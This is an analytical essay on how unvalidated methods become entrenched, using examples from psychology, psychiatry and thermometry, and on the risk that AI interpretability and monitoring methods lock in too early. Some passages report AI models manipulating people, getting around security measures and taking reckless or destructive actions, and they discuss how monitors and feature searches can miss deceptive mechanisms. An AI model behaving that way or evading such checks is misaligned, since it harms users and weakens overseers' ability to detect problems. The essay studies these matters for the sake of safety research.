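Simple probes have the strongest case for routine use because they take little compute and people can measure their mistakes. But an operator can't tell from a good AUC alone how many alarms will be false. Suppose a probe catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000. If 100 of 10 million conversations are attacks, the probe catches 90 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

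An operator could still use this probe to select conversations for a slower check, but should not let it block users automatically. A standard for probes should therefore require developers to report the share of attacks a probe catches and its rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic, and to remeasure both whenever they change the model.

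## How unvalidated methods became standard in other fields

People who use a probe can count its false alarms and replace it if there are too many. In psychology and psychiatry, methods became standard before anyone had counted their mistakes, and they stayed standard for decades after critics pointed out those mistakes.

### How a worse method can win

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a choice between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them (*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, 1989). Research methods often work the same way, because each new user may write software for a method, teach it to students or review papers that use it, which makes it more attractive to the next person.

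Suppose a field has equal numbers of theorists and experimenters, who choose between methods A and B in random order. Each person takes the method that is worth more to them at that moment, and keeps to their natural preference in a tie. In this invented example, a and b are the numbers of people who already use each method:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists | 10 + a | 8 + b |
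| Experimenters | 6 + a | 10 + b |

At first theorists choose A and experimenters choose B. If B gets three users ahead, theorists switch to it, because three extra users outweigh the two points by which they prefer A. If A gets five ahead, experimenters switch to A. After either switch, everyone chooses the same method, and its lead keeps growing.

Until that happens, each new arrival moves the lead one step, with equal chances in either direction. The chance that A gets five ahead before B gets three ahead is therefore 3/(3 + 5), or 3/8, even though B is better for the field as a whole, worth one point more than A on average with the same number of users. It takes an average of only 3 × 5 = 15 people for one method to win. If A wins, a small subsidy for B would have no effect after that, because A's lead keeps growing.

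Lock-in can also be harmless, as it was when clockwise hands became standard. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, mentions a 1433 clock in Florence Cathedral whose hands turned anticlockwise. Such clocks disappeared after about 1550.

The evidence is poor for Arthur's example of harmful lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, traced most claims for the rival Dvorak layout to the writings of August Dvorak. He also supervised the Navy study that people often cite in the layout's favour. Margolis and Liebowitz also argued that markets can move away from an inferior standard, because the owner of a better technology can afford to pay early adopters to switch. Sony's Betamax video recorders had a two-year lead over VHS and still lost, mainly because VHS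 tapes could record for longer.

They accept that this remedy may fail outside markets, where nobody owns the alternatives. Research methods usually have no owner, so nobody makes money by persuading researchers to use, for example, a better statistical test.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish avoidable mistakes from choices that look wrong only in hindsight. If a field adopts the worse of two methods when nobody could have known better, a rule against early standards would not necessarily have helped.

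### When everyone sees the same bad result

Arthur's adopters know how much each method would benefit them, but researchers often have to find out by trying, and they stop learning about a method once nobody uses it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this fact in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) to show how sharing results can do harm.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. It really is better, but both get slightly discouraging results, of a kind that has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. If everyone shares their results, the most optimistic researcher updates as follows:

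odds = (0.66/0.34) × (0.4/0.6)² ≈ 0.86

The probability is about 46%. The other three are now even more doubtful, so all four return to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from working on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at 56% and run another experiment.

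Zollman then simulated larger groups. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group reached a conclusion quickly but settled on the inferior method more often. When researchers sat in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, misleading results took longer to spread and somebody was more likely to keep testing the better method, although good results also spread slowly.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this benefit depends on the problem being hard. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, groups reached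 the better method in 99.12% of runs with full sharing and 100% with the ring, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for full sharing.

So the model is a poor argument for secrecy. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better protections for hard problems, such as having some researchers keep testing an unpopular method or requiring a minimum amount of data before anyone rejects one. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, similarly concludes from the wider literature that a variety of approaches helps groups with difficult searches but makes little difference in easy ones.

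### One routine from two theories

Psychologists rarely tested results for statistical significance before 1940. According to *Statistical Rituals* (Gigerenzer, 2018), a typical experimental article of the 1920s described individual participants in detail, and researchers judged for themselves whether a difference was real. Ivan Pavlov and Jean Piaget made their names without significance tests. In the 1930s, American psychologists wanted to show education officials that their work was useful. The officials asked whether a new teaching method raised average performance, so psychologists began comparing groups and needed a way to distinguish a real difference from chance.

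Statisticians had two theories about how to do this. Ronald Fisher tested a single "null" hypothesis, for example that two groups do not differ. The test gives a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Fisher expected researchers to use judgement in choosing the hypothesis and deciding what a low p-value meant. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted researchers to state a second hypothesis and to decide before the experiment how often they would tolerate false positives and missed effects. That meant checking the test's power, its probability of detecting a real effect. Fisher called Neyman's approach "childish", and Neyman described some of Fisher's tests as "worse than useless".

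Most textbook authors merged the theories and did not mention the dispute. They taught researchers to follow the same procedure every time: assume there is no difference, reject that assumption if p is below 5%, and accept their own hypothesis. Neither camp had recommended a fixed 5% threshold for all purposes. J. P. Guilford's textbook, first published in 1942, was probably the most widely read. Its 1965 edition cited about 100 authors but left out Neyman and Pearson. Gigerenzer blames the wish for an objective method that needed no judgement, and publishers who wanted a single recipe. By 1955–56, more than 80% of articles in four leading psychology journals reported significance tests.

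The routine left out power, and an invented example shows why this matters. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, in experiments with 50% power. They then repeat every experiment that gave a significant result:

| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 900 |
| Significant the first time | 50 | 45 |
| Significant again | 25 | about 2 |

Only about 27 of the 95 significant results, or 29%, hold up when the studies are repeated. Many psychologists expected far more. Gigerenzer combined surveys on beliefs such as that a p-value of 0.01 means a repeat would succeed 99% of the time. Among academic psychologists, 20% of those who taught statistics or methodology and 39% of the others held a belief of this kind, as did 66% of students. A 1975 textbook had taught this belief, which gives people little reason to check whether a result repeats.

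The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats found them. The merged theory contributed to this, but so did journals' preference for positive findings and universities' rewards for publishing them. Gigerenzer argues that incentives can't be the whole explanation. When Geoffrey Loftus became editor of *Memory & Cognition* in 1993 and asked for graphs and confidence intervals instead of routine p-values, many authors insisted on their p-values. This is weak evidence for Gigerenzer's view, because the authors may have wanted to satisfy the next journal they submitted to.

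The routine let editors apply the same rule to every paper, even when they knew little about its subject, and significance tests do help people avoid mistaking random variation for an effect. But psychologists could have had these benefits without the confusion, since some textbooks, including one from 1952, taught the two theories separately. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, this looks like an avoidable mistake.

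### Agreeing on a diagnosis

Psychiatrists needed a standard more urgently. In a study published in 1972, hospital psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia much more often than those in London. Most of the difference disappeared when a single research team assessed the patients in both cities. Trials of a treatment for schizophrenia meant little if doctors in different hospitals gave that diagnosis to different kinds of patients.

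The American Psychiatric Association responded in 1980 with the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Robert Spitzer led the work, which replaced short descriptions with explicit criteria. Since a revision in 1987, for example, a diagnosis of major depression has required at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest.

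The aim was reliability, meaning that different doctors give the same patient the same diagnosis. Psychiatrists measure it with a score called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two doctors each give a diagnosis to half their patients, they will agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

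A reliable category may not correspond to a single illness. Doctors could define a disease as a cough with a temperature above 38 °C and agree almost perfectly about who had it, but their patients would include people with influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis. The rule for depression allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. The 1980 manual acknowledged in its introduction that most of the criteria rested on clinical judgement and that nobody had yet fully validated them against evidence such as family history or response to treatment.

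People soon had practical reasons to ignore the warning. Insurers wouldn't pay without a diagnosis from the manual, drug companies ran trials on patients who met its criteria, and students learned those criteria to pass exams. As in Arthur's model, each group that adopted the categories made them more useful to the others.

Steven Hyman directed the US National Institute of Mental Health, the main American funder of psychiatric research, from 1996 to 2001. In *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010), he argued that psychiatrists had come to treat provisional categories as real things, an error called reification. He wrote that researchers who wanted grants or publications had to organise their studies around the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, so they seldom collected evidence that could show where its categories were wrong.

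NIMH began building an alternative, the Research Domain Criteria, in 2009. Researchers using it start from a function, such as response to threat or working memory, and may study it in people with several diagnoses or none. They combine measurements of genes, brain circuits and behaviour with self-reports. In April 2013, weeks before the manual's fifth edition appeared, NIMH's director Thomas Insel announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories.

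The framework has not replaced the manual, and NIMH did not design it for use in clinics. Critics also point out that it began from its own unproven assumption that mental disorders are disorders of brain circuits. It is therefore hard to say how much faster psychiatry would have progressed without the 1980 categories.

The DSM also made useful research possible. With shared criteria, interviewers in the early 1980s could survey about 20,000 Americans and estimate how common each disorder was. Geneticists later used diagnoses to select patients from many countries and pooled their data. In 2013 they estimated a genetic correlation of 0.68 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, where 0 means no shared inherited influences and 1 means complete overlap. Research that relied on the two diagnoses therefore produced evidence against a sharp boundary between them.

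Even the gain in reliability was smaller than many people assumed. In field trials for the DSM-5, two clinicians interviewed the same patients separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression.

### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Temperature is a more encouraging case. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang describes how people built a dependable scale while they still disagreed about what heat was. Many thought it was a fluid called caloric.

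People developing thermometers first needed fixed points, and early suggestions included the melting point of butter and the temperature of a deep cellar. The boiling point of water seemed better, but it varied more than people expected. Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air from water and heated it to about 112 °C before it boiled. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, which gave steadier readings, although nobody could properly explain why.

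Makers then had to choose a liquid. Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between, as these figures from the 1830s show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Finding out which liquid expands evenly as temperature rises would require a thermometer already known to be accurate. De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give 50 degrees. Mercury thermometers came closest to that reading, but the test assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which others disputed.

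In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tried a more modest test, which required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed because they differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers passed even when Regnault varied the density of the air, so he adopted air as his standard without claiming to know what temperature really was. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, began to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and the air thermometer turned out to need only small corrections.

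Regnault's test could only rule out types of thermometer whose instruments gave different readings from one another. It could not prove that air thermometers were accurate, since they might all have been wrong in the same way. But together with a habit of treating each scale as provisional, the test was enough for people to improve the standard before they had the right theory.

### When an early standard does harm

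These three cases differ in many ways and are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest what to check before adopting a standard whose validity is still unknown.

It matters whether ordinary use exposes a method's mistakes. Anyone could put two thermometers in the same bath and see them disagree. In psychology, a false finding looked like a true one until somebody repeated the experiment, which seldom happened. Gigerenzer cites a 1959 analysis of 362 psychology articles that found no attempt to replicate any of them. In psychiatry, doctors could see when they disagreed about a patient's diagnosis, so they worked on agreement. But it took decades of genetic and clinical research to show that a diagnosis they agreed on might combine several illnesses.

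A provisional standard is also much safer when researchers keep their raw observations, because they lose less when they revise the standard. Physicists could convert old mercury readings to the air scale with a table of corrections, so earlier measurements remained useful. When a psychologist reported only "p < 0.05", later readers could not recover the exact p-value. Similarly, a researcher who recorded a patient's diagnosis but not the symptoms cannot reclassify that patient under new criteria.

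A formal procedure for revision is not enough to ensure that a field replaces unvalidated methods. The American Psychiatric Association published new editions of the DSM in 1987, 1994 and 2013, and the editors could have replaced categories each time. But they had good reasons to leave them alone, because large changes would have disrupted insurance, drug trials and long-running studies.

Finally, somebody has to keep working on alternatives to the standard method. Thermometers were cheap, and physicists could compare mercury, alcohol and air without anyone's permission. Research on mental illness is expensive, so a funder that accepts only one set of categories can nearly eliminate the others. Zollman points out that individuals tend to explore too little, because they take the risk of trying an unpopular method while everyone shares the benefit. NIMH could take that risk for psychiatry,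 but it began building its alternative almost thirty years after the 1980 manual.

Funding rival methods also delays agreement, and simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues show that the delay may bring no benefit. If one method is clearly better, a few good comparisons will reveal it, and the field can adopt it. The case for funding several methods is strongest when the differences between them are small, data are scarce and few people are working on the problem.

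## How interpretability could settle too early, and how to avoid it

Interpretability methods have spread before without being properly checked. In the 2010s, many researchers explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. People often judged a map by whether it looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

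### Saliency maps and random weights

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the saliency map from a trained network with the map from a network of the same design with random weights. If the map stays the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned in training. One version of the test randomized the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and measured how much each map changed.

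| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much the answer's score changes with a small change in each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Does much the same for a late layer, which gives a coarse heatmap | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
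| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel by its gradient | Still looks similar, but positive and negative values are scrambled |

The last method can produce a convincing map by accident. Suppose four pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is background. If a trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.3, multiplying them by the pixel values gives the map 0, 0, 0.8, −0.3. A random network with gradients of −0.4, 0.9, −0.6 and 0.7 gives 0, 0, −0.6, 0.7. Both maps outline the digit because the multiplication sets every background pixel to zero. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

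A second test used training images of digits with shuffled labels, so that a network could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. If a network were trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

The tests soon became standard, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists them among the ways to evaluate attribution methods. But the results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes networks that had to label one object in a picture containing several. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers still agree that a map can't explain a network it ignores, but a method that fails a test on one task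 may still work on another.

### What attribution scores cannot tell a user

Some researchers hoped that methods with mathematical guarantees would be safer. Two such methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, are both *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. Linear means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function and baseline.

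Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these rules can make the scores useless for common questions. An invented example shows the problem. Two lenders' models use only a credit score, and the table gives the probability that each approves a loan:

| Credit score | 500 (baseline) | 700 (applicant) | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
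| Model B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for both models. The applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher credit score would help. It would under model A but not under model B, so the attribution can't answer the question. If a model adds up contributions from several inputs, linearity extends this problem to each input.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for models as flexible as neural networks, someone who relies on such scores may do no better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, and the scores could work better on real models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of simple models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Researchers in one study of clinical trials concluded that eligibility criteria with scores near zero had no effect on patients' survival, but the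 theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general.

They propose instead to decide exactly what the user needs to know and then query the model many times. In the example, one query at 720 is enough to answer the question.

### Still the usual choice

Medical researchers still use attribution methods widely. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies used some explanation method, 31 of them Grad-CAM. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 40 of 213 studies did, with Grad-CAM, SHAP and the related method LIME the most common. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* calls Grad-CAM "the de facto standard for medical images".

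Grad-CAM passed the 2018 test, so these researchers have not simply ignored the evidence. But passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the model. *StoneXAI-Net*, a paper on kidney stones, says that researchers often present heatmaps without measuring their accuracy, so that the explanation is "demonstrated rather than assessed". Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, list the lack of standard ways to evaluate explanations among the field's main challenges. Medical imaging has therefore settled on a method without agreeing on how to test whether its explanations are right.

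In finance, regulators have begun to recommend particular tools. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a survey in which feature importance and SHAP were the methods that British financial firms used most. It also summarises guidance in which the international association of insurance supervisors suggests that insurers could deploy complex AI only together with tools such as Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) or LIME. The association acknowledges that these tools have limits and recommends considering simpler models where the limits matter. Even so, one of its sample explanations for customers gives driving history a "40% impact" on the premium. A customer could easily infer from this how to lower the premium, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this kind of inference is unreliable. CDBF, a Swiss centre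 for banking law, also advises banks to include SHAP and LIME tests in independent reviews.

Convenience explains much of this. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that companies usually start with an off-the-shelf model and think about explanations later. Few have the staff to build an interpretable model from the start, so most add an explanation tool that works on any finished model.

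### How newer methods could become fixed

Mechanistic interpretability could settle in the same way. Each new user of a method makes it more attractive to the next, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. The evidence is stronger for some of the ways this could happen than for others.

Software is one way the field could settle too early. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have developed most current methods for transformers that predict one token at a time. These methods work less well on other designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, patching an activation may change which experts later layers use, so the measured effect mixes the effect of the patched information with that of the change in routing. Researchers have adapted steering vectors and some other tools to different designs, so the field can still change, but anyone who proposes a new unit of analysis must first write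 new software. Orgad and colleagues add that outsiders must learn specialised libraries before they can use these methods.

Public collections of trained autoencoders, such as Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, save people even more work. According to Barez and colleagues, training a set of cross-layer transcoders (relatives of sparse autoencoders that track features across layers) can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights. A student with a small budget therefore has good reason to download a trained autoencoder. Studies that use the same one are easier to compare, but they also share its flaws. If one of its features misses some cases through absorption, every study that relies on that feature will miss them too.

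These collections haven't locked the field in so far. Google DeepMind lowered the priority of autoencoder research within a year of releasing its own, and by 2026 other groups were working on neurons, weights and lenses. Courses are also unlikely to lock the field in, since those at Stanford and Northeastern mostly teach older methods. Employers could narrow the field more if they hired mainly for experience with one tool, but that is speculation.

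Benchmarks can become targets. Seven months after Adebayo and colleagues published their tests, another group released *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). Passing had become a selling point, although the tests were meant to reject bad methods and could not certify good ones. Orgad and colleagues think interpretability suffers from the opposite problem, because new methods don't have to improve on an established benchmark as they do in most of machine learning. They credit progress elsewhere partly to moving from easy benchmarks, such as handwritten digits, to harder ones. A benchmark does less damage as a target if researchers replace it once methods can pass it without being useful.

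AI agents could spread a method faster than any of these. Barez and colleagues describe agents that can use probes, autoencoders and circuit discovery as ready-made tools. In a typical pipeline, an autoencoder extracts features and a language model describes each one from the texts that activate it most. A second model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text, and the description is accepted if the prediction is close. This check would not separate Anthropic's two "green" features, which were active on similar text but had different effects, and a pipeline could repeat such mistakes across millions of features. Barez and colleagues also fear a loop in which developers use automated findings to improve the models that produce the next findings, raising scores without improving understanding.

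Agents might also make it easier to abandon a method. They can run experiments using only prompts, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which trained explainers gave agents no clear advantage. If developers reward agents for correct answers, the agents have no reason to prefer autoencoders, but they would have one if developers rewarded high feature-description scores.

As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random share of automated explanations, for example 5%. For a million features, that means 50,000 explanations, or about 830 hours of work at one minute each. A random sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points, but it would not find rare errors. The experts would also need to test what the features do, because reading the labels would not have distinguished the two "green" features.

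### Who already relies on interpretability evidence

Among AI developers, Anthropic is the clearest example. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company tested the model for 24 hours before releasing it in its internal agentic tools, and interpretability staff were on the team that reviewed the results. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same site, describes a pipeline that flagged training transcripts where a feature's activation was in the top 1%, and found cases of manipulation and of the model getting around security measures. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 then introduced its own internal monitoring by referring to the earlier card, as a procedure readers already knew.

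If this kind of monitor flags the top 1% of the transcripts it checks, it will always flag something, even when the model behaves perfectly. That is fine for choosing what to read, but the number of flagged transcripts wouldn't measure how often the model misbehaves.

In the summary of a June 2026 safety report, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated that Claude Mythos 5 was aware it was doing something wrong during some reckless or destructive actions. In September, when the company investigated the cybersecurity incidents, it called findings from activations inconclusive on their own. The two statements do not contradict each other, because they concern different behaviour, but someone who read only the June summary would not have known how cautiously to treat this kind of evidence.

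Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers could come to rely on an interpretability method even if no law names it. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. In the text that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". If experts came to describe an interpretability method as state of the art, developers might feel obliged to use it. The code also recognises alternatives that achieve equal or better safety, so developers could still choose another method.

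Strict demands for understanding can have a similar effect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks not to treat an outside supplier's model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. No bank could literally meet that standard for a large language model. A bank that wants to use one anyway has a strong incentive to accept whatever explanation is available.

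Some of this would be easy to reverse. Anthropic can replace a monitor between one model and the next if it keeps the transcripts and can recompute the activations. Rules that name a tool are harder to undo, because companies buy software, train staff and write contracts around them. Tools are also harder to replace when their results are compared over time. A developer that reported fewer active "deception" features with each new model would lose its trend line if it switched dictionaries, even to a better one.

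Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. They imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless-looking labels might still contribute to deception. In another example, the analysis covers only 30% of a model's computations.

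The second example allows a rough calculation. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model contained a deceptive mechanism, equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it in the part they examined. After they find nothing, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07

The search has reduced the risk from 10% to about 7%, a small improvement. A report that said only "no deceptive mechanism found" would sound much more reassuring. Nobody can yet measure what share of a model's computations an analysis covers, so the true reduction is unknown.

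### What waiting costs

Leaving everything open also causes problems. Researchers have repeated each other's work on probing and patching because they did not share a literature. Orgad and colleagues complain that many papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternative approaches and do not check whether findings hold for other models, datasets or tasks. A reader of two such papers often can't tell which method is better.

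People outside the field also have to make decisions without a standard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the lack of accepted explanation methods, especially for newer kinds of AI, as a barrier to meeting existing rules. Without such methods, a supervisor might forbid a useful model or approve a dangerous one. The researchers suggest that regulators could sometimes allow better-performing models that are hard to explain, with other safeguards such as limits on where banks may use them. This may be wiser than requiring explanations that nobody knows how to check.

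In medical imaging, researchers who needed some explanation adopted the most convenient one while it was still unclear how to test it. If interpretability researchers postpone all standards, users may set them by default, also by choosing what is most convenient.

### Remedies and their weak points

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods, so they would start with the tests. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorem that people should define the task before choosing a tool. A lender, for instance, might have to show that its explanations predict whether a change would help an applicant more accurately than querying the model does. It could use any method to pass that test, including one not yet invented.

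Tests can also be wrong or become targets, as happened with saliency maps. That is a reason to use several and to change them, but requiring tests is still different from requiring a method. When guided backpropagation failed one test and passed another, researchers learned something about both, which they would not have done if a rule had simply required them to use guided backpropagation.

Another remedy is to publish more replications and failures. Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform for this, and the BlackboxNLP workshop has added a track on reproducibility. But researchers have more incentive to develop new methods. Orgad and colleagues say that reviewers accept papers for new methods and may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". A replication can be even less novel than a practical demonstration. Access is the harder problem, because most methods need a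 model's weights and the leading companies keep theirs secret. Outside researchers repeated some of Anthropic's Jacobian lens experiments on an open model, which supports the method but cannot confirm what the company found inside Claude. Companies could let outside teams repeat selected analyses under supervision, though this would take time and require giving up some secrecy.

The most common proposal for rules is to make them easy to revise. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter urged the European Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Developers who sign the code must date and number each new version of their safety framework and explain what changed. Barez and colleagues want regulators to re-examine automated findings whenever developers improve the pipeline or retrain the model.

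This field can change a lot in two years. If a rule had required autoencoders in the summer of 2024, much of the enthusiasm for them would have faded well before the rule's first review. More frequent changes would make it harder for companies to plan, and the chairs gave predictability as their reason for a regular schedule. The history of the psychiatric manual also suggests that editors with the power to replace a category often leave it alone. One solution is for requirements to use a particular method to expire automatically unless reviewers find new evidence for them, while requirements to report raw results and error rates stay in force.

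Finally, funders can support rival programmes. Madsen and colleagues ask researchers to look beyond explaining finished models and designing readable ones, and describe three newer directions: models built so that people can easily measure whether an explanation is faithful, models trained to make explanations faithful, and models that produce an explanation with each prediction. Barez and colleagues want money spread more widely, across interpretability, behavioural testing, monitoring and governance.

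Spreading money thinly could leave every programme too small to succeed, and simulations in the tradition of Zollman's suggest that variety helps mainly when the problem is hard. Interpretability is probably hard enough, since careful teams have disagreed even about networks that only do arithmetic. But new programmes can repeat old mistakes. Madsen and colleagues recall that researchers once treated attention weights as explanations because anyone could read them. Others then showed that earlier layers may already have mixed information between words, so a high weight on a word did not mean that the word itself mattered. Madsen and colleagues therefore want new approaches to be tested for faithfulness as strictly as old ones. Funders could require this, and ask each team to say in advance which result would count against its programme.
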